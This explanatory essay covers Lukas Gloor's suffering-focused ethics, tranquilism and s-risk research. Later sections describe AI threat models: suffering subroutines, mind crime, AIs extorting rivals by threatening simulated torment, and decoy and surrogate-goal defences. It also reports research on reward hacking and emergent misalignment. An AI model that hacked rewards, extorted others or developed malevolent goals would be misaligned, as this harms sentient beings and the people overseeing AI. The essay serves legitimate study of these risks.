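# Lukas Gloor on suffering-focused AI safety and moral anti-realism

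## Gloor's career and his case for giving priority to suffering

Lukas Gloor is a Swiss writer on ethics and the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. In 2017 he worked in Berlin at the Foundational Research Institute, part of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. The institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, aimed mainly to reduce severe suffering in the far future. By 2023 Gloor was writing of "former colleagues" there, and in November 2026 the center's *Team* page did not list him among its staff, affiliates, trustees or advisers. He still publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum.

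Some terms recur throughout his work. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, and AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, and moral anti-realists deny this. Gloor is an anti-realist, but he doesn't think all moral views are equally good. In *Moral Anti-Realism* (Gloor, 2022), the summary of a nine-post series, he calls morality "real" but under-defined, meaning that some moral questions have several defensible answers.

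Gloor is most concerned about s-risks, or suffering risks, whose definition has changed. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defined them as risks of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than there has been in the whole of Earth's history. The Center on Long-Term Risk later replaced this comparison with past suffering. Its newer definition, which now heads the notes of its talk *S-risks* (2017), covers events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering.

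Gloor gives two reasons for the switch. Under the old definition, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches could pass for an s-risk because of its size, and readers took this to mean that someone should prevent the whole utopia. He and his colleagues never intended that, but they heard the complaint for years. He also worried that s-risks would start to look unimportant if the label covered outcomes that even people devoted to reducing suffering would not prioritise. Strictly speaking, the word "severe" in the 2017 wording already excluded headaches, but it did not exclude a vast and mostly happy civilisation in which a tiny fraction of minds suffer horribly. The newer wording can exclude that case, provided that much worse futures are likely enough to account for most of the expected suffering.

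### Four intuitions

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular weight to preventing suffering, though most allow that other things matter too. Gloor and Adriano Mannino had spent years arguing about population ethics (how many beings should exist, and how well off they should be) before they set out their argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). They offer four intuitions, any one of which could justify giving priority to suffering, rather than deriving their view from a single principle.

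One intuition goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A thought experiment with two planets illustrates it. On one, 1,000 beings live in misery, and a visitor could give them the means to live happily. The other is empty, and the visitor could fill it with 1,000,000 happy beings. Many people would fly to the miserable planet first, although the other trip yields a thousand times as many happy lives. But hardly anyone would keep 1,000 existing beings happy if that meant creating 1,000,000 miserable ones. So potential suffering seems to count in full, unlike potential happiness. Gloor and Mannino admit that this is hard to turn into a theory. If adding any happy child to the world is neutral, then adding a very happy child is no better than adding a fairly happy one.

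Another intuition is that nothing can make up for torture-level suffering. In this thought experiment, the reader chooses between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. The choice excludes the usual reasons for enduring pain, such as loved ones or a life's work, so only the experiences themselves are compared. Some people would refuse the torture and some would accept it, though the essay gives no figures. Its more interesting argument addresses those who would accept. Someone at the beach may gladly walk barefoot over hot sand to get to a swim. If the same person controlled a supercomputer that could run conscious states, they could devote 10% of its resources to painful hot-sand moments and 90% to happy swimming moments, with no memory or anticipation linking the two. It is much less obvious that this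 second trade is worth it, because the craving for the swim made the walk worthwhile, and nobody who suffers on the computer gets to swim.

The essay also claims that values other than reducing suffering have diminishing returns. Its example adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people live in perfect happiness, and someone offers to multiply their number by a billion, but everyone, old and new, would then have a good deal of mild and moderate suffering and some moments of strong suffering, in lives still worth living on the whole. Most people would probably decline. Many of them would still welcome doubling the perfectly happy population, so they value extra happy lives, but less as the numbers grow. Suffering seems different, since one more tormented being is equally bad however many others exist. Giving extra happy lives any value is, taken strictly, incompatible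 with Narveson's principle, which gives them none.

The remaining intuition is that happiness is the absence of suffering. In a thought experiment, a thousand perfectly contented Buddhist monks sit in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would release a harmless gas that makes them euphoric until they die. Pressing it seems nice but not at all urgent. Nobody would say the same of a button that turned a thousand people's mild pain into agony. One objection is that the example depends on the status quo, because taking euphoria away from monks who already had it might feel like a loss. Gloor and Mannino partly concede this but reply that the monks would still be perfectly fine afterwards.

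### Tranquilism

Gloor developed the monks' case into a theory of well-being in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tranquilism* (2017), a draft he meant to submit to a philosophy journal. The rival theory, hedonism, places experiences on a scale from bad through neutral to good. Tranquilism's scale has no positive half. A moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone exactly when that person has no craving for change, and stronger craving makes it worse. In rough notation, a hedonist values a moment at *p* − *s*, pleasure minus suffering, while a tranquilist values it at −*c*, where *c* is the strength of craving.

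Gloor's argument depends on his definition of a craving as a consciously felt need to change something about one's current experience. A craving can arise when someone focuses on a pleasure they lack, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette, or on something unpleasant in the present, from a tight shoe to a pain they would do anything to end. Cravings differ from preferences, since a sleeping person still prefers to finish a degree but feels no craving. They also differ from reflective desires, such as wanting to eat healthily because it serves one's goals.

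A craving can also stop being a problem without being satisfied. An office worker who longs for the beach may fall into a good conversation with a colleague and forget about it. Nothing is wrong any more, even though the worker never reaches the beach. Gloor infers that the problem was the longing itself. He is interested in pain asymbolia for the same reason. People with this rare condition report feeling pain that does not bother them. If there is no moral reason to prevent such pain, then ordinary pain is bad because of the need for it to stop.

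Contentment is the state in which no such need is present. Gloor's examples are meditative calm and flow, the absorption of someone playing music or a video game when the task seems to run by itself and time flies. Few people would call these states intensely pleasurable, but someone in them feels that nothing is missing. Pleasure also brings contentment, by filling attention so that itches, worries and boredom drop out of consciousness. It is therefore valuable as a means, and more of it adds nothing once the cravings have gone. Gloor illustrates this with someone lying half-asleep and comfortable at three in the morning who learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available after a minute's walk through the cold, but that they will remember nothing of it afterwards. They might go because experiencing great pleasure is one of their goals, or because imagining it starts a craving,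 but Gloor says it is perfectly fine to stay in bed.

Some people will find that their own minds do not work this way. Early readers of the draft pointed out that looking forward to a holiday seems to be a craving that feels good. Gloor answers that the person planning the holiday already feels good and has no need to escape the present moment. But he acknowledges that people who are often motivated by such anticipation may find tranquilism less convincing, and that different people may reach different conclusions through introspection. This is a large concession because most of the evidence for tranquilism comes from introspection.

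### Ord, Shulman and the charge of bleakness

Much criticism of these views targets negative utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against several versions. The strictest version holds that only suffering counts. Against it, Ord imagines a painless utopia of love and joy whose people are about to lose nearly all their happiness, leaving muzak and potatoes as their only pleasures. A strict negative utilitarian would not care whether this happened.

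Tranquilism seems vulnerable to the same example. Gloor compares eating pizza with eating potatoes, and holds that someone absorbed in the potatoes and longing for nothing else is having a flawless moment. He replies that tranquilism only covers the value of moments of experience, and that other principles cover the rest of morality. The citizens of Ord's utopia have friendships and plans, and losing those can matter in its own right. This reply works for people who already exist. But when the choice is between creating a joyful population and creating a merely contented one, nobody yet has plans to thwart, and Gloor has to accept that neither is better. He does accept this, since he holds that creating new happy beings is never valuable in itself.

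He treats the best-known objection similarly. R. N. Smart argued in 1958, and Ord repeats, that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world to end its suffering. Gloor grants that there is "a sense in which" an empty world is better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but says stronger reasons can override this judgment, such as people's wish to go on living and the value of cooperating with those who hold other views. He gives no rule for how strong these reasons are, so whether they override it depends on the rest of a person's ethics.

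Ord's continuity argument, which bears on the claim about torture, starts with a series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is at most *k* times as bad as the next, then after *n* steps the agony is at most *kⁿ* times as bad as the pinprick, which is a finite number. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so enough happiness outweighs the agony, even the agony of a million people. Anyone who denies this must accept either a jump in badness between two nearly identical pains or a point beyond which no amount of further happiness can add even a little value. Ord finds both options very unintuitive. The 2016 essay acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and leaves it unsolved, but its claim about diminishing returns suggests a possible answer. If the value of happiness approaches an upper limit, that claim amounts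 to the second option. People who reject the larger population in the Repugnant Conclusion may already believe something similar.

Ord also objects that negative utilitarianism is worse for everyone, which he finds the hardest problem to accept. People often accept suffering for the sake of happiness, at the gym or when sprinting for a bus, and their lives go better for it. Suppose everyone would accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. A theory that weights suffering heavily enough forbids this trade, even though it would benefit everyone involved. Gloor can let people make such trades for themselves, since the trades follow from their own goals. The supercomputer example is meant to show that the same exchange rate does not apply to strangers who suffer without receiving the happiness. In one direct reply to Ord's essay, Knutsson (2016) complains that it makes strong claims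 without pointing readers to the published work that disputes them.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the far future, raises a different doubt. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computing hardware that produces as much pleasure ("hedonium") or as much pain ("dolorium") as possible per unit of energy. He argues that the two would be equally efficient. Brian Tomasik observes in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that for most people, no single joy is worth torture of the same length. Shulman explains this asymmetry by evolution. One injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal or mating can gain as much, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer of artificial minds would not face this constraint.

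Knutsson (2017) accepts that beings could feel far more pleasure and pain than humans do, but disputes the claimed symmetry. A tranquilist can reject the comparison altogether. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes this position: there are no pleasures "on the other side" of a perfectly content state, so it makes little sense to ask whether the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain. This is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already find tranquilism plausible. For everyone else, Shulman's point weakens the torture intuition in particular, because refusing the forty years of bliss may only reflect how limited human pleasures are. His point does not affect Narveson's principle, which concerns who exists rather than how intensely they feel.

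In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) criticises a separate evolutionary argument, the "Evening Out Argument", which holds that natural selection makes wild animals' suffering less intense where it is frequent and nearly unavoidable. He replies that animals would stop foraging if hunger lost its force, and that baby sea turtles, most of which die young, still need pain to protect limbs that the survivors will use for decades.

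Many people reject suffering-focused views simply because the views seem bleak. They might point to the experience of holding one's newborn child for the first time. Gloor responds by distinguishing two kinds of motivation. Impulsive motivation comes from moment-to-moment cravings, while reflective motivation concerns what a person wants their life to be about, such as love, achievement or helping others. He argues that people who call tranquilism bleak are expressing their reflective motivation, since they know that they value more than the absence of suffering, and he says that he does too. Holding the newborn is moving largely because of the child's place in the parent's life, and the experience would lose much of its appeal if it rested on false memories.

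Tranquilism is a claim only about the impulsive side, which it says is more about escaping suffering than pursuing pleasure. Gloor gives it authority mainly in population ethics, because beings who do not yet exist have no life goals to consider. This answers the complaint that he ignores what people live for. His choice is defensible, but the lack of life goals does not require it. It is less clear why the impulsive side should decide the matter when there are no reflective goals to consult, or whether such goals are really absent. Many people have reflective wishes about future generations, including that there be many of them and that they flourish.

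### Why felt badness does not prove an objective morality

In the seventh post of his series, Gloor explains why he rejects the claim that the bad feeling of suffering reveals a moral fact, even though this claim would suit someone who wants suffering to have priority. Several hedonists make it. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, for example, says we can recognise the goodness of pleasure by looking inward, just as we can recognise the brightness of yellow in our experience of a lemon. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, presents arguments of this sort as support for moral realism.

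Gloor's main argument splits the statement "pleasure is good" into two claims. The first is that pleasure, other things being equal, is unobjectionable and often something people come to desire. This is uncontroversial but settles very little. The second is that everyone should pursue pleasure with an optimising mindset, so that more is always better, no state without pleasure is desirable in itself, and anyone who fails to value some pleasure is making a mistake. Introspection can support only the first claim, because the second is about how to act in every situation and not only about how pleasure feels. Gloor suspects that hedonists find the first claim compelling and mistake its appeal for support for the second.

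Gloor's evidence is that thoughtful people disagree. He imagines a world in which everyone is about to enter a machine that will supply a perfect virtual life. Two lovers who were parted eleven years ago are queuing a few kilometres apart, each believing the other dead. If nobody tells them the truth, each will soon enjoy a blissful reunion with a simulation of the other. A hedonist should let them go in, since that makes them happy sooner. Many people would tell them, and Gloor sees no error of reasoning in that. He thinks some hedonists overlook such cases because they already assume that there must be one moral theory for everybody, and a simple theory looks like the best candidate. Sinhababu, for example, argues that moral disagreement discredits every source of moral belief except introspection on pleasure and pain. This is a reason to become a hedonist only if there is an objective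 morality to find.

The case is harder to make about pain. A machine that produced nothing but unbearable torment would be about as bad as anything could be, and it is hard to imagine a thoughtful person disagreeing. But that agreement extends only to the modest claim. It leaves open how much happiness, freedom or life one should give up to prevent a given amount of pain, which is where suffering-focused views differ from their rivals. Gloor applies the point to his own position as well, and thinks that someone who decides, on reflection, not to make reducing suffering a goal has made no mistake.

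## How advanced AI could cause or prevent vast suffering, and the fail-safe proposals

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) pointed out that futures in which people lose control of an AI could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. He argued that some researchers should work out which of these futures are worst and how to avoid them. Most early writing about superintelligence had treated human extinction as the worst possible outcome. Gloor credits the paper's central idea to Brian Tomasik, who is now an adviser to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

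Part of the appeal is that avoiding a limited set of terrible outcomes should be easier than securing a reliably good future. For a reliably good future, the right people have to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it good values, and have a satisfactory account of what those values are. They may also need to get its decision theory right, meaning the rules by which it chooses between actions. Gloor uses the term "fail-safe measures" for safeguards that reduce the suffering an AI causes if control fails.

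Gloor sorts the bad outcomes by how much control the builders had. Sometimes they get the AI they wanted, and its goals are the problem. They might have it give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of the owners would enjoy hurting others. In a near miss, careful builders give their AI goals that refer to humanlike beings and to conditions that should be good for them, but an error or loophole makes those conditions miserable, and the AI fills the universe with these beings. If the builders have no control at all, the AI's goals probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, and suffering is a by-product. For instance, to learn about aliens it might meet, the AI could rerun Darwinian evolution many times on planet-sized computers, in enough detail that the simulated animals suffer.

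### The paperclip protector

The standard example of an uncontrolled AI is the paperclip maximizer, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The suffering would come from what the AI builds along the way, such as robot workers and scientific simulations. Gloor argues that the amount of suffering depends on what the AI gives up by building them.

A paperclip maximizer will run a simulation only if the results lead to more paperclips than it could have made from the same energy and matter. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one existing paperclip safe, has no better use for the rest of its galaxy once it has good defences. It would therefore make sense for it to run one more simulation of possible alien attackers, even if doing so might reduce the danger to the paperclip by only one part in a trillion. Suppose, for illustration, that a maximizer spends 1% of its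 resources on such computations and a protector spends 90%. If they control equal resources and their computations are equally prone to suffering, the protector causes ninety times as much suffering.

This mattered for research priorities in 2016. DeepMind's successes had made reinforcement learning, or training by reward, look like a plausible route to superintelligence. A pure reinforcement learner might "wirehead" by taking control of its own reward signal. It would then only have to protect that signal, much as the protector guards its paperclip. Gloor therefore thought safety work on reinforcement learning was especially promising, including research on how to interrupt such systems safely.

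He adds in a footnote that protectors may be easier to compromise with, so a maximizer could offer a protector some benefit in return for making paperclips with its spare resources. The protector would then have a reason to use fewer resources for simulations after all. It might also run out of useful things to compute and leave most of its galaxy idle. The two AIs do differ as he argues, but that isn't enough to determine which would cause more suffering.

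The losses from delay can also make an AI with kinder goals reckless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second that space colonisation is delayed. Sotala and Gloor note that an AI that maximised happiness minus suffering and took this figure literally might send out colonising robots that suffer, because designing ones that don't would take time. In 2016, Gloor proposed cooperation between value systems as an answer. An AI that also gave weight to the concerns of suffering reducers might avoid most of this suffering while giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happiness it could otherwise create.

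### What a superintelligence could prevent

In their 2017 paper, which reprints some of the 2016 material, Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers horribly at some point, and the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives are the larger group among everyone who will ever live.

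In a civilisation of 10²⁰ people where 1% were miserable and the rest happy, 10¹⁸ people would be miserable, more than a hundred million times the number of humans alive today. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, the total is 9.9 × 10¹⁹ − 10¹⁸, or 9.8 × 10¹⁹. The amount of suffering is astronomical, but the outcome is not net negative by head count. If the miserable share rose to 60% for an era, that era would be a net suffering outcome, but happy generations before or after it could keep the all-time balance positive. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept such an era in exchange for enough happiness elsewhere. Someone who thinks that nothing can make up for torture would not. A head count also doesn't measure how intense the suffering is.

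A superintelligence could prevent almost any of these outcomes if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Some of the dangers it could remove come from ordinary competition. If people learned to copy human minds into computers, and anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be the most productive, employers who used them would drive out those who didn't, even if nearly everyone disliked the result. Other dangers come from cruelty, and Sotala and Gloor imagine online games full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt. The victims could far outnumber the players, since a player of today's games may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents.

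Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, is more hopeful, arguing that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming exists because it produces meat efficiently, and a more efficient way of growing meat from cells could end it. West concedes that efficiency could also favour the sentient game characters. If Shulman is right that pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure among those who build such minds could lead to more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering outcomes less likely. But they reply that someone could also produce suffering on purpose, to extort those who want to prevent it, which makes astronomical suffering outcomes more likely.

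Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable in probability to extinction but don't estimate either probability. They list plausible ways s-risks could come about, which is enough to justify research but falls well short of showing that the probabilities are similar.

### What a superintelligence could cause

A superintelligence could itself cause suffering by creating suffering subroutines, which are parts of an AI system, such as worker robots or software agents, that can suffer. Evolution arrived at pain as a way to guide behaviour, so pain may be the simplest way to do it. A superintelligence that needed huge numbers of workers might therefore build them to feel pain, and it would have no evolved empathy to discourage it.

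The AI might also have no reason to give its workers any joy. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would need workers that avoid damage, but it might have little use for friendships among them. How much suffering a careless AI would create depends on what can suffer. The amount would be enormous if very simple algorithms can, but suffering subroutines would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued.

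Mind crime, a term from Bostrom, is harm to simulated minds inside an AI's computations. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in such detail that they are conscious, put them through many situations and then delete them. It might also blackmail someone by mistreating simulated minds or threatening to.

Bostrom uses the term "flawed realization" for something very close to a near miss, in which the AI's goals match human values in most respects but contain a flaw that drastically changes the result. Sotala and Gloor take an example from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values from human history could give this kind of concern too much weight and rank it above preventing pain. Sotala and Gloor warn that such an error might lead to much more suffering than completely alien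 goals would. This is plausible because an AI whose goals are about sentient beings will create a great many of them. Progress in alignment could therefore turn some remote failures into near misses, although this doesn't settle whether it raises or lowers s-risks overall.

### Fail-safe measures

Gloor's first remedy, which he calls differential progress, is for safety researchers to compare approaches by how bad their likely failures are and solve the problems behind the worst failures first. Later progress would then be less likely to end in a near miss. Researchers might ask, for example, whether it is more dangerous to write out an AI's goals explicitly or to have the AI work out what people would want on reflection. By the same reasoning, Gloor argues that if an AI architecture is advancing quickly, is hard to control and would fail horribly, safety researchers should concentrate on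 it, provided they don't speed up its development.

A backup goal is a simpler, less ambitious goal that an AI switches to if the implementation of its main goal fails safety criteria set by its builders. The backup goal might be to buy time while people solve alignment properly. Gloor thinks it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the criteria, and to make the AI switch in the right circumstances. The switch looks especially hard to get right for near misses, because designing a test that could spot a subtle error in an AI's picture of human values would take much of the understanding that the builders lacked in the first place. An unambitious goal isn't automatically safe either, as the paperclip protector shows.

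Sotala and Gloor warn against using suffering reduction as a backup goal, though it might seem the obvious choice. It could give other AIs a reason to create suffering. If several superintelligences share the world and one has switched to this goal, a rival can threaten to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless that AI hands over its resources. The threat has force because the target's goal is to prevent suffering. If the target refuses, the rival may carry out the threat to make its next one credible.

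Dummy goals are for research teams that do not expect any danger. A team testing an early system has to give it some goal, and Gloor suggests offering teams one that is easy to program and poses problems interesting enough to measure progress. The goal should also lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. He gives no example, and these requirements conflict, since a goal that keeps posing interesting problems may also keep an AI seeking more resources.

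The remaining proposal deals with a flipped sign. An AI could contain a full description of human values, written as a function *U* that scores possible futures, and pick the future with the highest score. A small error could make it maximise −*U* instead, and it would then seek out the worst future that humans can imagine. The proposal comes from *hyperexistential separation*, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky advises keeping AI designs far from any that could bring about a fate worse than death. A full description of human values violates this principle even without a sign error, because it also identifies the most effective threat against the AI.

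Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to *U*, a second function that treats the appearance of a certain meaningless string on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. An AI with a flipped sign would then cover the universe with pieces of paper bearing the string, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips, and an extortionist would threaten to print the string. But an AI with the correct sign would realise that the event is only likely because its own goals single it out. It would therefore leave the decoy out of any successor it built, and the successor would lack the protection.

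Yudkowsky's deeper solution is to keep information about which outcomes are worse than death out of early AIs. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved, without a complete account of human values. People labelling examples for it would give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. If a sign error reversed the AI's goal, it could still kill everyone, but it would not have the information to pick out worse futures. The drawback is that this rules out giving an early AI the goal of learning all human values, as some alignment proposals aim to do. Yudkowsky thinks accepting this drawback is worthwhile because the very worst outcomes are a small fraction of the possibilities, so designers can stay far away from them.

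Gloor included this principle in a list of design levers in 2023. Detailed forecasts of the far future are unreliable, he reasoned, but agents tend to go on pursuing their goals as circumstances change, so shaping the AIs that come next is a comparatively dependable way to influence what happens later. His other suggestions were:

- training early AIs to reason only about the near term, or otherwise keeping them from modelling distant superintelligences;
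- preventing powerful AIs that judge everything by its consequences, especially if they have no concern for human values and little to lose;
- preventing malevolent or antisocial traits, perhaps by studying why such traits evolved in humans and changing the incentives in training;
- steering development towards similar AI designs and better coordination, if several powerful AIs emerge at once.

A paperclip maximizer has little to lose by bargaining recklessly, because an empty universe and a human utopia are about equally bad to it: neither contains paperclips. This complicates Gloor's 2016 argument, in which the maximizer seemed the less dangerous of the two AIs because it wasted little on simulations. It could be the more dangerous one in a world with several powerful AIs.

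### After language models

Some of Gloor's assumptions from 2016 fit less well now that leading AI systems are built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. He pictured builders writing a goal into an AI. Today's developers train a model and then find out how it behaves in situations the training did not cover, so there is no obvious place to install a backup goal. He also thought that an uncontrolled AI's goals would probably not concern sentient beings unless its design imitated the brain. A language model's design does not imitate the brain, but the model still absorbs a great deal about people from its training text, including how they hurt each other. This also makes Yudkowsky's advice to leave out information about human values look very hard to follow. The worry about wireheading remains relevant, since developers still use reinforcement learning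 and models do learn to "reward hack", meaning they score well by exploiting flaws in the test.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how a model's character forms. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, a persona is a collection of traits that tend to occur together in the training text. When developers reinforce one trait, the model may pick up others that go with it. The Center used to focus on suffering that results from conflict between AIs, but it now also considers AIs that are spiteful, sadistic or punitive for other reasons. It would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious, which is close to Gloor's thinking in 2016. But the agenda doesn't mention him, and his 2023 list referred readers to an earlier agenda from the Center, so the overlap does not show that he influenced its present work.

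Much of the evidence for this approach comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on insecure computer code became misaligned in much broader ways. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and with training data ranging from reward hacks to bad medical advice. Some have also found features inside the models that correspond to personas and help cause the effect.

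According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original paper, then worked on a paper on reward hacking and a case study in which the training data showed no misaligned behaviour. The Center also led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general trait. The Center was one of several contributors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done follow-up work.

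It is uncertain how much these experiments reveal about future AIs. Minder and colleagues argue that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training. In *a case for model persona research*, the Center's researchers concede that trying to encourage or suppress traits may be misguided if future AIs behave like perfectly rational maximizers, which is roughly the kind of AI Gloor had in mind in 2016. The Center is nevertheless concentrating further on this area, and announced in July, in its *Summer Update 2026*, that it would narrow the agenda to malevolent personas.

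Its other agenda deals with conflict and extortion. Suppose two AIs each commit irrevocably to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Their demands add up to 120%, and neither can back down. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni proposes changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. The AIs could agree to simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting one. Or an AI could build a successor with a "surrogate goal", a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Anyone threatening the successor would then target the surrogate, and carrying out the threat would do less damage to what the first AI cared about. This resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, except that the decoy had to be worse than anything else.

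An AI might still refuse such an arrangement if it expects the other side to bargain harder once conflict would do less damage. Safety rules that seem sensible could also prevent one. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The Center is testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these arrangements, and is preparing to have AI research assistants work on some of the theoretical questions. It has very few people working on this agenda, and planned a four-week online course for August 2026 to find more.

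## Which risks to work on if preventing bad outcomes comes first

People who agree that preventing suffering comes first could still work on causes as different as averting nuclear war, aligning AI and campaigning for animals. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor worked out which efforts to improve the long-term future make sense for them.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

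Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice, given the facts about the world. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad futures less likely, while upside-focused views mainly recommend securing very good ones. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused, even though it weighs happiness and suffering equally, because he thinks people could create far more happiness in the future than there is suffering to prevent. If the future were almost certain to be terrible, classical utilitarianism would become downside-focused.

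Tranquilism is downside-focused, and so are most views on which creating new happy people has little value. Gloor also counts rights-based theories as downside-focused, since their duty not to cause harm is usually stricter than their duty to do good. He disagrees with Ord, who argued that preventing extinction should get particular emphasis under such theories.

Gloor suggests that a view that trades happiness against suffering is downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 to 1,000 times more important than creating optimised happiness (the best happiness that advanced technology could produce). He told a reader that his own guess for the threshold was about 100 and that he had mentioned 1,000 to be on the safe side. It is hard for people to tell which side of the threshold they are on, because nobody has experienced either extreme and happiness and suffering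 have no natural units.

Another reader objected that the label groups theories with little in common. A strict negative utilitarian might want to destroy the world, while someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight might want humanity to colonize space. Gloor replied that he was sorting views by the work they recommend once people take the facts into account, and that these recommendations fall into roughly two clusters. He later conceded that some plausible views may not fit on the spectrum.

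In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Gloor had already explained why the facts matter so much. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets are utopias, others mix great happiness with serious suffering, and some are horrific. Buying more tickets is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Someone whose exchange rate is 100 should want more tickets if they expect 1,000 units of happiness per unit of suffering, but not if they expect 10.

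Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated that the future will contain a million times more happiness than suffering. At that ratio, even someone who thinks it takes 1,000 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering should work on reducing extinction risk. Althaus and Gloor think the estimate is much too high and suspect wishful thinking, though they accept that the ratio is above one and plausibly quite a bit above it. Two people with identical values can therefore have opposite priorities if they disagree about the ratio.

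Gloor uses a comparison to show why downside-focused people should prioritize making astronomical suffering less likely. Suppose that 10% of futures continue as now, with all suffering confined to Earth, and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. For illustration, assume that a future of the first kind contains 1 unit of suffering and a future of the second kind contains a million. Turning every future of the first kind into a perfect paradise would prevent 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units in expectation. Cutting the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9% would prevent about 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, a hundred thousand times as much.

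With these numbers, cutting the probability of the catastrophe by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would do as much good as the paradise. That makes the argument powerful but hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a project has changed the probability of a distant catastrophe by so little, or even whether the project has raised or lowered that probability.

Views also differ on how good a vast, happy future would be if 1% of people lived in constant misery. On an upside-focused view, it is almost as good as a flawless paradise. On a weakly downside-focused view, it is about as good as present conditions continuing on Earth, and on a strongly downside-focused view, it is considerably worse. Still, nearly everyone would welcome a targeted way to end the misery and keep the happiness. Gloor thinks people worried about s-risks should look for such solutions.

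All this assumes that very bad futures are likely enough to worry about. Althaus and Gloor point out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If there were ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. In 2018 Gloor guessed that a near-ideal future was about 40 times less likely than all the futures combined in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. But he told a reader that the very best outcomes seem a lot more likely than the very worst, because a future civilisation would aim for the best ones. In his view, most futures are somewhere in between.

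### Extinction risks other than AI

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would also prevent humans from colonising space, which would remove almost every way they could cause suffering on a cosmic scale. But a misaligned AI that wiped out humanity might well colonise space itself. Work on AI risk can therefore reduce both extinction risk and s-risks, whereas for other extinction risks the two aims may conflict.

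How much they conflict depends on whether a catastrophe would prevent colonisation or only delay it. A delay matters little, since galaxies last for billions of years. After talking to researchers, especially at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Gloor guessed that 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay colonisation. Some people would probably survive, the population would recover, and even slow technological progress would eventually make colonisation possible.

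The other 7–20% of catastrophes would prevent colonisation for good. If a catastrophe has, for example, a 10% chance of happening, preventing it raises the chance of colonisation by only 0.7 to 2 percentage points. Gloor writes that preventing all such risks would make colonisation "10-20% more likely", which is roughly right only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. His figures are personal estimates, and he told a reader that this was the part of the post he knew least about.

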